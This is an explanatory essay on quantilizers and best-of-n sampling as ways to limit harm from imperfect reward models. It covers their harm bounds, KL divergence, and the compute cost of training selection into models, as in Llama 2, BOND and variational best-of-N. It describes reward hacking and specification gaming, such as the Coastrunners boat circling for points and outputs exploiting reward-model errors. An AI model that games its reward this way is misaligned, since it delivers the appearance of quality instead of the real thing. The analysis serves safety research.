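# Inference cost and quantilizer safety: what happens when repeated sampling is trained into the model

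## Quantilizers, best-of-n sampling and what it means to distill them

A quantilizer is a rule for choosing actions that limits the damage an AI system can do when the goal its designers gave it is slightly wrong. The system picks at random from the top-scoring slice of a set of ordinary actions, the kind a trusted person might have taken, rather than taking the action with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, proposed the rule in a workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes.

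The rule is easy to apply to a language model by generating many candidate answers, scoring them, and returning one of the good ones. But each answer a user sees then takes as much computation as the whole batch. Developers usually prefer to do the selection once, during training, and then deploy a model whose first answer resembles a selected one. This takes much less computation per answer, but it is no longer the procedure Taylor analyzed.

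### Scores that are only roughly right

Designers can rarely specify everything they want from a system, so they specify something close to it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects cases where this went wrong. One learning agent, set to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners, maximized its score by going round in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without ever completing the race.

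For language models, the score often comes from a reward model. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) explains that answering a question like "How helpful is this response?" takes careful human checking, which is too slow and costly to repeat for every output. Instead, people compare pairs of answers, and the reward model, a second neural network, learns from those comparisons to score the preferred answer higher. Its score is a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for quality. A test suite's score for code is also a proxy, since a program can pass its tests and still be bad.

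*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-n sampling can go wrong when the reward model's score tracks true quality only on typical outputs. Picking the top scorer from a large pool favors untypical outputs, some of which score high because they are good and others because the reward model is wrong about them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as what happens when, past some strength of selection, the true reward falls even though the proxy reward keeps rising. It calls this point the hacking threshold. A designer who knew the threshold could stop just before it, but finding it requires the true reward, which nobody can measure easily.

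### The rule and its bound

A quantilizer gets around this ignorance by using a base distribution P over actions that the designers trust, such as the things people do in that situation, weighted by how often they do them. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability in P, and draws one of the kept actions with probability proportional to P. It imitates P at q = 1 and becomes an ordinary maximizer over the actions in P as q shrinks towards zero.

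Suppose a building manager's assistant has ten possible plans for cutting the electricity bill and ranks them by projected savings. If P gives each plan a probability of 0.1, a 0.2-quantilizer keeps the best two and picks each with probability 0.5, five times its base probability.

Now suppose the top-ranked plan saves the most because it shuts off the fire alarms. A sensible manager would almost never do that, so P gives this plan 0.001 and each of the other nine 0.111. The top fifth of the probability then contains the alarm plan (0.001), all of the second plan (0.111) and part of the third (0.088). The quantilizer divides these by 0.2, so it chooses the alarm plan 0.5% of the time, the second plan 55.5% and the third 44%. A maximizer would shut off the alarms every time. If doing so causes 100 units of harm and the other plans cause none, the expected harm is 0.1 for imitation, 0.5 for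 the quantilizer and 100 for the maximizer.

The general property is that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P. With Q for the quantilizer's distribution, Carey states it as a lemma:

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action a.

The quotient Q(a)/P(a) is the density ratio, and the lemma caps it at 1/q. Multiply both sides by the harm c(a) that each action does, add up over all actions, and the cap carries over to expected harm:

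E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c]/q,

provided that harm is never negative. In MIRI's terms, relying on a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much in expectation as relying on its base distribution, and relying on a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much.

The designers don't need to know which action is harmful, or even to have thought of fire alarms, and this is most of the argument's appeal. But how much the bound protects against harm depends on how safe P is. If one base action in a hundred is a disaster, a 0.01-quantilizer could cause a disaster every time without violating the bound.

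### Running one on a language model

Nobody can write down P explicitly for an open-ended task. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes using a language model trained on human text instead. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text, and each generation is one draw from that distribution. The post suggests prompting the model to describe how a good person would do the task, but notes that the model may instead produce the plan of someone who merely thinks he is good. In practice, P would be a model that its developers already judge safe enough to imitate.

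Given P and a reward model, the procedure has two stages. The first stage draws a large batch of answers to a given prompt, say 1,000, scores them all, and finds the score that only the top tenth exceed. The second stage, which statisticians call rejection sampling, draws new answers one at a time and returns the first one that exceeds that score. Each draw passes with probability q, so the second stage takes 1/q draws on average, which is ten for q = 0.1 and a hundred for q = 0.01. But at q = 0.1, about one query in a hundred needs more than 44 draws.

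The threshold also depends on the prompt. A reward of 7 may be excellent for an answer to a hard question and mediocre for an easy one, so the system has to estimate a new threshold for each prompt. If the threshold is too high, the system runs at a smaller q than its designers intended, and the bound is weaker.

A sampler can avoid the threshold by generating a fixed batch of N answers and returning one at random from the best k. An answer has N chances to appear in the batch and, if it makes the top k, a one-in-k chance of being returned, so its density ratio cannot exceed N/k. With N = 40 and k = 4, the cap is 10, the same as for a 0.1-quantilizer.

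### Best-of-n

Setting k to one gives best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes it as simple, popular and hard to beat. In OpenAI's tests of WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, the best of 64 samples outperformed a version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

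Best-of-n maximizes only over a batch of n answers drawn from P. An answer y can be selected only if it is in the batch, and the probability of that is at most n·P(y). The density ratio relative to P is therefore at most n, so expected harm is at most n times its value under P, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

Quantilizers and best-of-n still spread their choices differently. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, derives the exact best-of-n distribution. If u is the share of P's outputs that score no higher than y, the probability of y under best-of-n is P(y), times a penalty u^(n−1), times a correction between 1 and n. For long texts, where the same answer almost never appears twice in a batch, the correction is close to n, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of y by about n·u^(n−1). With n = 16, the very best answer becomes 16 times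 as likely as under P and an answer at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely, while the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 makes every answer in P's top sixteenth 16 times as likely and excludes the rest, which make up more than a third of best-of-16's answers.

Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n beats a single draw from P on the proxy score at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16. True quality may improve by less, or get worse.

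### KL divergence

Papers on this subject seldom report density ratios. They report the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence between the new distribution π and the base distribution:

KL(π‖P) = E_{y∼π}[ln(π(y)/P(y))].

The divergence is the average natural logarithm of the density ratio over outputs drawn from π. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical. Every answer that clears a quantilizer's threshold has the same ratio, 1/q, so the divergence is ln(1/q), or 2.77 nats for q = 1/16. This formula is a special case of a rule that OpenAI gives for any procedure that returns the first sample to land in a chosen set.

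For best-of-n, the usual formula for KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n, which is about 1.84 nats for n = 16. This is lower than the quantilizer's figure because best-of-16 gives most of its answers a ratio well below 16. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which researchers had quoted as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Their toy model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n returns the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n is moderate and each of a language model's possible answers is improbable. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way. It also bounds the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that can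 put more weight on large ratios than KL does. For the member of that family that puts the most weight on large ratios, the bound is ln n, the logarithm of the largest possible ratio, or 2.77 for n = 16.

The gap between 1.84 and 2.77 is small, and for best-of-n it hardly matters which number we quote, because the procedure caps both. In general, though, KL can stay low while a few rare outputs become vastly more likely than they were, because KL is an average. The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the largest ratio of new to old probability, so a low KL does not ensure it.

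### Selecting at deployment, or training on the selection

Quantilizing and best-of-n both leave the model's weights unchanged and do the extra work when a query comes in. Lambert (2025) stresses this about best-of-n in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers refine language models after their initial training. He adds that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use more computation per query, often rely on related techniques. We can call all of these methods explicit sampling.

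In best-of-n sampling, selection pressure grows with the logarithm of n, while the compute required grows in proportion to n. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning could typically move a model about 10 nats from its starting point before true quality began to drop. Best-of-n would need roughly 60,000 samples per answer to move that far. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes from the same arithmetic that quantilizing probably cannot compete with training a bigger model for longer. A commenter on the post suggested getting around this by training a student model on the filtered outputs.

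The simplest form of amortized selection uses supervised fine-tuning, which continues training a model on example answers, adjusting its weights to make each next word of the example more probable. When the examples are the winning answers from many best-of-n rounds, the model gradually learns to write similar answers without running any rounds. Lambert calls this recipe rejection sampling, but OpenAI uses the same phrase for best-of-n at deployment and statisticians use it for the threshold procedure, so "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" is clearer.

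Sessa and colleagues aim to distill best-of-n into the policy (the model viewed as a way of choosing outputs), so that it needs one sample where best-of-n needs n. They also show that fine-tuning on the winners reduces the KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution to the trained policy. If that divergence reached zero on every prompt, the trained policy would be the best-of-n distribution, and the cap of n on the density ratio would hold for it too.

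Real training does not reduce the error to zero, and it covers only the prompts in the training set. Carey encountered the first problem early, in experiments where the quantilizers were networks trained to copy the top-scoring human demonstrations. He warned that the guarantee applies to the quantilizer's exact distribution, which such a network only approximates.

Repeated sampling caps harm because it can return only outputs drawn from the base model, and a rare output has only n chances to appear in n draws. A trained policy draws once from its own distribution, so any limit on how often it produces outputs that the base model would almost never produce must come from something other than the sampling procedure.

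## What repeated sampling costs and when training it in pays for itself

Best-of-n sampling generates and scores n answers for every query. If generating one answer takes one unit of compute and scoring it takes s units, explicit sampling takes n(1 + s) units per query, while a trained policy takes one. With n = 16 and a small reward model, explicit sampling uses close to 16 times as much compute as the trained policy. A reward model as large as the generator roughly doubles that ratio, because it has to process all the tokens (the word fragments that language models work in) in every candidate.

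Best-of-n needs fewer draws than the other sampling procedures for the same protection. To cap the density ratio at 10, best-of-n takes 10 draws, a random pick from the best 4 of 40 takes 40, and the threshold procedure takes about 1,010 on a new prompt. Best-of-n is therefore the hardest of the three for training to beat on compute.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025) write in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that best-of-n reduces throughput, the number of answers a system can produce in a given time, by a factor of n. Like Sessa and colleagues, they train a model to avoid this reduction.

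### Computation, throughput and waiting time

Repeated sampling generates n times as many answers, but the hardware cost can rise by a smaller factor, and the user's waiting time by a smaller factor still. This is because of how chips serve a language model, which the research institute Epoch AI explains in detail in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

Serving a request has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens in parallel and store the intermediate results in a "KV cache", so they don't have to recompute the prompt for each new token. In the second, decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time, reading the model's weights from memory again for each one. Many users can share each reading, so adding users adds little time to each step until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion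 parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. In that setup, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 870 simultaneous users.

On a full rack, each request takes about 1 millisecond of the rack's arithmetic for the prompt and 0.5 for the answer, so sixteen separate requests would take 24 milliseconds. But sixteen draws for one query share a prompt, so the rack can process it once and reuse the cache. The total is then 1 + 16 × 0.5 = 9 milliseconds, six times as long as a single request. All of the saving comes from processing the long prompt once, so for a one-line question with a long answer the ratio is nearly 16.

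Extra draws look cheaper on a half-empty rack, because the rack has to read the weights anyway. By the same formulas, 100 users occupy the rack for about 0.92 seconds with one answer each and about 1.67 seconds with sixteen answers each. These times are idealized. When Epoch AI calibrated its model against real measurements, its estimate of a full rack's throughput fell from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. Few operators have half-empty racks, however. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply them 3.4-fold, so in practice the fifteen extra draws take the place of other customers' queries.

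Repeated sampling can also make users wait longer. At 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed that Epoch AI assumes users will accept, a 1,000-token answer takes 29 seconds. Generating sixteen such answers one after another would take almost eight minutes. Generating them in parallel takes about as long as generating the longest one, plus scoring time. This saves no computation, but it makes best-of-n usable in a conversation. Users still see nothing until the whole batch has been generated and scored, whereas an ordinary chatbot shows its answer word by word as it generates it.

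### When training pays back

Amortized selection moves the sampling into training, where it takes a fixed amount of compute. GovAI's technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* calls this inference during training, as opposed to inference at deployment.

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 training prompts, samples 16 answers to each, and fine-tunes the model on the best answer to each prompt for three epochs (passes through the data). If one unit is the compute needed to generate one answer, and scoring is left out for now, sampling takes 1.6 million units. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, count each training token as about three times the compute of running the model on it, so fine-tuning takes about 100,000 × 3 × 3 = 900,000 units. The total is 2.5 million. Each later query takes one unit instead of 16, so the savings make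 up for the sampling and fine-tuning after about 167,000 queries.

With M training prompts and e epochs, the break-even number of queries is

M(n + 3e)/(n − 1).

As n grows, this approaches M. Sampling for one training prompt takes exactly as much compute as answering one user by best-of-n, so a developer who uses a larger n breaks even sooner. A developer who already serves best-of-16 to users, and has permission to keep the winning answers, needs no extra sampling to get the training data. That developer only has to recover the 900,000 units of fine-tuning, which takes 60,000 queries.

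For a large service these numbers are small. OpenAI told Axios in 2025 that ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*. At that rate ChatGPT reaches the break-even point of 167,000 queries in about six seconds. OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer daily count, but The Stack, a technology news site, reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users at the end of March 2026, and more than 15 billion tokens a minute through OpenAI's interfaces for developers. If each of those users sent one prompt a week, ChatGPT would pass the break-even point in two minutes. If each developer request used 9,000 tokens, as in Epoch AI's example, the developer traffic alone would pass it in six seconds. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had passed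 a billion active users by July. OpenAI also found that users who stayed sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

The table varies the assumptions one at a time. The shared-prompt row uses the sixfold ratio worked out above. The last row adds spending on staff and testing equal to the cost of 50 million answers, which would be $500,000 at one cent per answer.

| Assumption | Training cost (million units) | Saved per query (units) | Queries to break even | At 2.5 billion a day | At 200 a day |
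|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 2.5 | 15 | 167,000 | 6 seconds | 2.3 years |
| Scoring costs as much as generating | 4.1 | 31 | 132,000 | 5 seconds | 1.8 years |
| Long prompt, shared cache | 1.5 | 5 | 300,000 | 10 seconds | 4.1 years |
| n = 4 | 1.3 | 3 | 433,000 | 15 seconds | 5.9 years |
| n = 64 | 7.3 | 63 | 116,000 | 4 seconds | 1.6 years |
| Nine failed runs before one succeeds | 25 | 15 | 1.7 million | 1 minute | 23 years |
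| Staff and testing included | 52.5 | 15 | 3.5 million | 2 minutes | 48 years |

No plausible assumption changes the answer for a service of ChatGPT's size. Even a hundred failed runs would cost it minutes of traffic.

At 200 queries a day, which one hospital's internal tool might receive, training rarely breaks even, because the hospital would probably replace the model first. It could break even on computation within three months by cutting the training set to 10,000 prompts, but the model would then be trained on far fewer kinds of question. Most small organizations don't face this choice because they rent a model from a large developer that has already decided based on its own traffic.

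Rare, high-stakes queries are the clearest case for sampling. A grid operator might ask an AI system fifty times a year whether a change to its control software is safe, with each answer requiring a long investigation that costs $10. Best-of-16 would add $150 per question, or $7,500 a year. Training on 100,000 such investigations would cost $25 million, if anyone could find that many realistic ones. Villalobos and Atkinson argue more generally that the right balance between training and inference depends on how many times the model will run, and that someone who expects to run it only a few times has no reason to economize on inference. A large service also gets some rare, high-stakes queries. Drawing sixteen answers for one query in a thousand would raise its computation by only 1.5%, provided it can tell which queries are dangerous.

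### What a unit of training buys

Fine-tuning on winning answers is one of several ways to use more computation in training so that less is needed at inference. A developer could also train a larger model, train for longer, or use more reinforcement learning, and researchers have tried to estimate how much inference each of these replaces.

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that, for repeated sampling on programming problems, a developer can make up for a tenfold cut in training computation by using about 28 times as much inference. This rate assumes that an imperfect filter chooses a few candidates from the batch. Accuracy stops improving past a certain number of samples because the filter doesn't reliably pick the right ones. Where an automatic test can check every candidate, the tradeoff extends to a thousandth of the training for a million times the inference. They have little confidence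 in this second figure, which extrapolates over twice the range of their data, and results on mathematics problems leveled off even with unlimited attempts. A reward model is an imperfect filter, so the first rate applies here. It implies that sixteenfold inference can substitute for at most about seven times as much training.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. He also found that cutting training computation by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. His own example points to a smaller increase. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match what models trained with 10^25 did with 111,300. That is a 14-fold difference, or about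 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in computation may be lower still, because the models with less training are probably smaller and use less computation per token. Inference therefore seems to be a somewhat better substitute for training than he concludes, at least on this benchmark. He also found diminishing returns to extra tokens in every period he examined, and Epoch AI notes that trading training for inference usually works only over a few orders of magnitude.

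Developers can also use more training compute to reduce inference compute, by training a smaller model on more text than would be efficient if only training compute mattered. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that this works because, at short context lengths, the compute needed to process a token is proportional to the size of the model. Villalobos and Atkinson calculate that using about 16 times as much training compute in this way can cut inference compute roughly fivefold. Developers evidently think this is worthwhile, since in Ruiloba Portilla's data the size of new models relative to the training-efficient size halves about every 15 months.

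Training on selected answers takes far less computation than these options. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, took about a trillion times the computation needed to process one token, which is enough for a billion answers of 1,000 tokens. The 2.5 million units in the example are 0.25% of that. If the fine-tuned model answers as well as best-of-16, no other use of training computation is nearly as efficient.

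### Ord and Epoch AI on recurring costs

Reinforcement learning is a related but more expensive method, and a dispute about it bears on whether per-query sampling can last. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that recent progress had shifted costs from training to use. By his account, reinforcement learning had taught models to reason productively at up to 30 times the previous length. This added perhaps 1% to the cost of training the first such models, but using them at full strength cost 30 times as much. A company pays for training once but for long reasoning at every use, so he argued that the expense "can't be made up in volume".

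Ord used a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, to estimate how much reinforcement learning would replace a given increase in inference. Increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while increasing reinforcement learning compute a hundredfold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Both lines are straight on a logarithmic axis and the second is half as steep, so raising the score from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. The training factor is the square of the inference factor, so replacing a sixteenfold increase in inference would take 256 times as much reinforcement learning.

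Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile while it made up a tiny share of the training budget. Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between o1 and its successor o3 raised total training costs by about a tenth and was worth as much as using three times as many reasoning tokens. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as the initial training, a further tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He thought that xAI had already reached this point with Grok 4 and that the other leading developers were close to it.

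For initial training, Ord treats a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute as equivalent to a 100-fold increase in training compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a range that includes this rate, with a tenfold increase in inference compute worth a roughly 3-fold to 10-fold increase in training compute. Both agree well with Villalobos and Atkinson, but the agreement is not independent confirmation, because the Forethought essay cites their work along with a 2021 study of the board game Hex. Ord cites the Hex study and Epoch AI, which published Villalobos and Atkinson's work.

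Epoch AI replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepted that having more users doesn't reduce the cost of each use of a model, but disputed that the burden lasts. Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

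The reply also questions Ord's exchange rate. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its chart, and Ord reads his slopes off a handful of points. A later study, at much smaller scale, found that one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another. Ord's figure of 10,000 could therefore easily be too high, and better methods would strengthen the case for training over sampling. But Epoch AI notes in a footnote to its reply that Ord mostly considers longer reasoning and leaves out methods such as best-of-n, so the returns to inference may also be higher than he suggests.

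Other estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of running a whole benchmark at a given score, and also finds that it falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The rate varies with the score, from a factor of 1.7 a year for the weakest models on GPQA Diamond to 31 for the strongest. Ruiloba Portilla gets a median of 73 a year for a composite index, but a different way of averaging gives 32,000, and leaving out one outlying group of models brings that down to 27. An earlier Epoch AI study of token prices found a median of 50, but Epoch AI now calls it less than ideal evidence because it ignores how many tokens reasoning models use. The range of 5 to 10 seems the safest, though even that may overstate the trend. Epoch AI warns that distilled models (smaller ones trained to imitate larger ones) do disproportionately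 well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

Ord and Epoch AI are partly describing different customers. Last year's level of capability costs far less this year, but customers who always want the best available model don't pay less. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that inference costs may rise simply because the tasks are larger. A model that does a week's work should use more tokens than one that does an hour's. On this view, usefulness depends on the cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. Best-of-16 raises that fraction sixteenfold while the task stays the same. If one answer costs 1% of a human's fee, sixteen cost 16%, which is still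 a bargain compared with hiring someone but a poor one compared with a rival model that does the task for 1%.

### Falling prices and the n-to-1 ratio

Falling prices do make repeated sampling affordable in absolute terms. Suppose an answer costs one cent today and best-of-16 costs 16 cents. If costs fall tenfold in a year, the answer will cost a tenth of a cent and best-of-16 will cost 1.6 cents. At that rate, sixteen draws will cost what one costs today after about 14 months. If costs fall fivefold a year instead, that will take about 21 months. A customer who would pay an extra cent or two for a safer answer can soon have it.

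The fall in price also benefits the rival who trained the selection into the model, so the rival is still 16 times cheaper. The break-even point stays at 167,000 queries because the training and the saving both consist of generated answers, and the price of an answer cancels out. If the volume of tokens grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it offsets even the tenfold fall in price, and the service spends as much on its extra draws as before.

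The ratio could get worse for a quantilizer. Prices are falling partly because of better chips and faster serving software, which help any model, and partly because developers replace models with smaller ones that perform as well, often by distillation. A quantilizer's guarantee refers to a particular base distribution that its developers have judged safe. A new, smaller model has a different distribution, so they would have to judge its safety again. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual fall in prices to algorithmic progress of all kinds. If a developer kept the old base model and missed all of this progress, its inference would cost 48 times as much as the rival's after one year and 144 times as much after two. That is the worst case, because the old model would still benefit from faster serving software, which accounts for some of the threefold fall.

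Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A 16-fold increase in serving costs would bring them to $38 billion, more than twice its revenue. If long prompts and shared caches held the increase to sixfold, serving would cost $14.3 billion and leave about 12% of revenue for everything else. A twofold or threefold increase would be painful but affordable.

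According to the same filing, serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computation, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. These figures complicate Ord's remark that leading developers already spend more on deploying their models than they did on training them, but they don't refute it. Ord was comparing a model's deployment with that model's own training, while the rest of Anthropic's spending also includes research on future models.

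Computing capacity is also a constraint, along with money. Anthropic told investors that demand regularly exceeds the computation it has available. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its usual rates, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports a 4.6-fold increase in a year in capacity for agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Even so, when capacity ran short earlier in 2026, Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours, and the head of its coding product said the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. If capacity ran short again, drawing sixteen samples per answer would be an obvious thing to cut.

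## How developers train selection into the model, from Llama 2 to reasoning models

Some early systems drew a batch of answers for every question. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 6,000 recordings of people answering questions with a simple text-based browser, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers. For each question, the system ran best-of-n with n set to 4, 16 or 64, repeating the web research for every answer.

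Reinforcement learning against the same reward model improved the starting model less. Human raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the starting model 68% of the time, but preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-64 alone. Besides the extra websites that 64 attempts can visit, the researchers suggest that the reward model may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit, because they had trained it mostly on answers from the starting model and from best-of-n. They also suggest that reinforcement learning leaves best-of-n with less to choose from, because it makes a model's answers less varied.

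Nakano and colleagues found that some repeated sampling, "but not too much", was efficient for a fixed budget of computation at answer time. The efficient combinations included best-of-4 for a model with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 for one with 13 billion and best-of-64 for one with 175 billion. Judging by parameter counts, generating 16 answers with the 13-billion model takes slightly more computation than generating one with the 175-billion model. If the comparison included both options, best-of-16 with the smaller model must have scored higher, or it would not have been efficient.

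*LaMDA* (2022) describes a Google chatbot in which a single model wrote candidate replies and predicted how human raters would judge them. The system discarded every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, ranked the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), and sent the top one. Scoring took very little extra computation, because the model had already processed the conversation and the reply and needed only a few more tokens to rate it. But the system still had to generate every candidate.

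Google used the same ratings for training. It scored 2.5 million dialogue turns from LaMDA's original training data, kept the 800,000 rated safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and fine-tuned the model on those. This is close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, except that the text came from existing dialogues rather than the model's own samples. Google also kept the filter at answer time.

### The Llama 2 procedure

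Meta did the selection in training. It built five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, the conversational form of its 2023 open-weight models, and used rejection-sampling fine-tuning alone for the first four.

In each round, Meta drew K answers to each training prompt from its most recent model, scored them with its best reward model at the time, and fine-tuned the model on the top-scoring answers. Meta also plotted the highest and median rewards in batches of up to 100 answers. As the batch grew, the highest reward kept rising while the median stayed flat, and Meta took the gap as the potential gain from training on the top-scoring answer.

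Meta had two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict. When it later used reinforcement learning, it used the safety score for prompts of a kind likely to draw unsafe answers and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's test data, that threshold caught 55% of unsafe answers, so on ordinary-looking prompts the rule might have scored nearly half of the unsafe answers on helpfulness alone.

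Meta also had to update the reward models, because each round changed the chat model's answers, and a reward model becomes less accurate on answers unlike those it learned from. Before starting the next round, Meta collected new human comparisons using the latest chat model. A developer who ran best-of-n on a fixed model would not have this problem in this form, because the base distribution would not change.

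Some rounds also made the model worse at things nobody was selecting for. The third version, which Meta trained only on samples from the second, had more trouble writing rhyming lines than earlier versions. From then on, Meta mixed in the best answers from all earlier rounds. It says this helped considerably but gives no figures.

Another complication is temperature, a sampling setting that makes unusual answers more likely when raised. For the reinforcement-trained model, Meta got the highest rewards from batches of 10 to 100 answers at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, and concluded that developers should readjust the setting as training proceeds. For a quantilizer, changing the temperature would amount to changing the base distribution, so a model that is safe at temperature 1 may be less safe at 1.3.

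For the last version, Meta applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to the rejection-sampling model. In a rejection-sampling round, all the answers come from the model as it was at the start of the round. PPO draws one answer per prompt, updates the weights, and draws the next answers from the updated model. It also penalizes KL divergence from the original model. Meta ran 200 to 400 steps. Each step took about 330 seconds for the largest model, for a total of between 18 and 37 hours.

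Only the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, generated samples for selection. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the answers selected from those samples. Each smaller model therefore learns to imitate the larger model's best of K answers, and this training target does not cap the density ratio relative to the smaller model's own base distribution.

### Losses that aim at the best-of-n distribution

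Fine-tuning on winners is only one way to copy best-of-n. In 2024, three groups working at about the same time started from the formula for the best-of-n distribution, which we can write B, and looked for better training losses. Their methods differ mainly in the direction in which they measure the KL divergence between B and the trained policy π:

forward: KL(B‖π) = E_{y∼B}[ln(B(y)/π(y))]

backward: KL(π‖B) = E_{y∼π}[ln(π(y)/B(y))]

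The forward divergence averages over the answers that best-of-n returns, so it is large when the policy rarely gives some of them. Fine-tuning on the winners minimizes this divergence. The backward divergence averages over the policy's own answers, so it is large when the policy gives answers that best-of-n would rarely return.

Suppose best-of-n returns each of two good answers about half the time, and a bad answer once in a million. A trained policy gives each good answer 45% of the time and the bad one 10%. Its forward divergence is only 0.11 nats, because the bad answer almost never appears among the winners, but its backward divergence is 1.06 nats. A second policy that always gives the first good answer has a backward divergence of 0.69 nats and an infinite forward divergence. For safety, the first policy's 10% of bad answers is the more serious error, and Llama 2's method of imitating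 winners corrects it only weakly.

Amini and colleagues use the backward divergence alone in their method, variational best-of-N. They optimize it with PPO, and a slightly simplified version of what they maximize is

(n − 1)·E_{y∼π}[ln F(y)] − KL(π‖P),

where F(y) is the share of the base model's answers that score lower than y. With n = 16, the first term gives the median answer −10.4, an answer at the 90th percentile −1.6, one at the 99th −0.15, and the very best answer zero. Going from the median to the 90th percentile is therefore worth almost nine points, and going from the 99th percentile to the top is worth next to nothing.

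Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the size of the reward, while variational best-of-N uses only its rank. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ordinary method's target is a policy proportional to P(y)·exp(r(y)/β). If a flaw in the reward model gives one answer a reward 10β higher than another's, this target multiplies the first answer's odds against the second by e^10, or about 22,000. The variational best-of-N target can multiply any answer's probability by at most n. Sessa and colleagues, who derived an equivalent reward for BOND, conjecture that relying only on rank makes the method more robust to reward hacking.

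BOND minimizes a weighted mixture of the two divergences, because the forward one alone can spread the policy too widely and the backward one alone can make it collapse onto a few answers. Estimating F takes many samples from the base model, and sampling is already the slowest part of this kind of training. The practical version of the algorithm therefore uses only three samples per prompt, one from the policy and two from an "anchor", a copy of the model that lags behind the policy during training.

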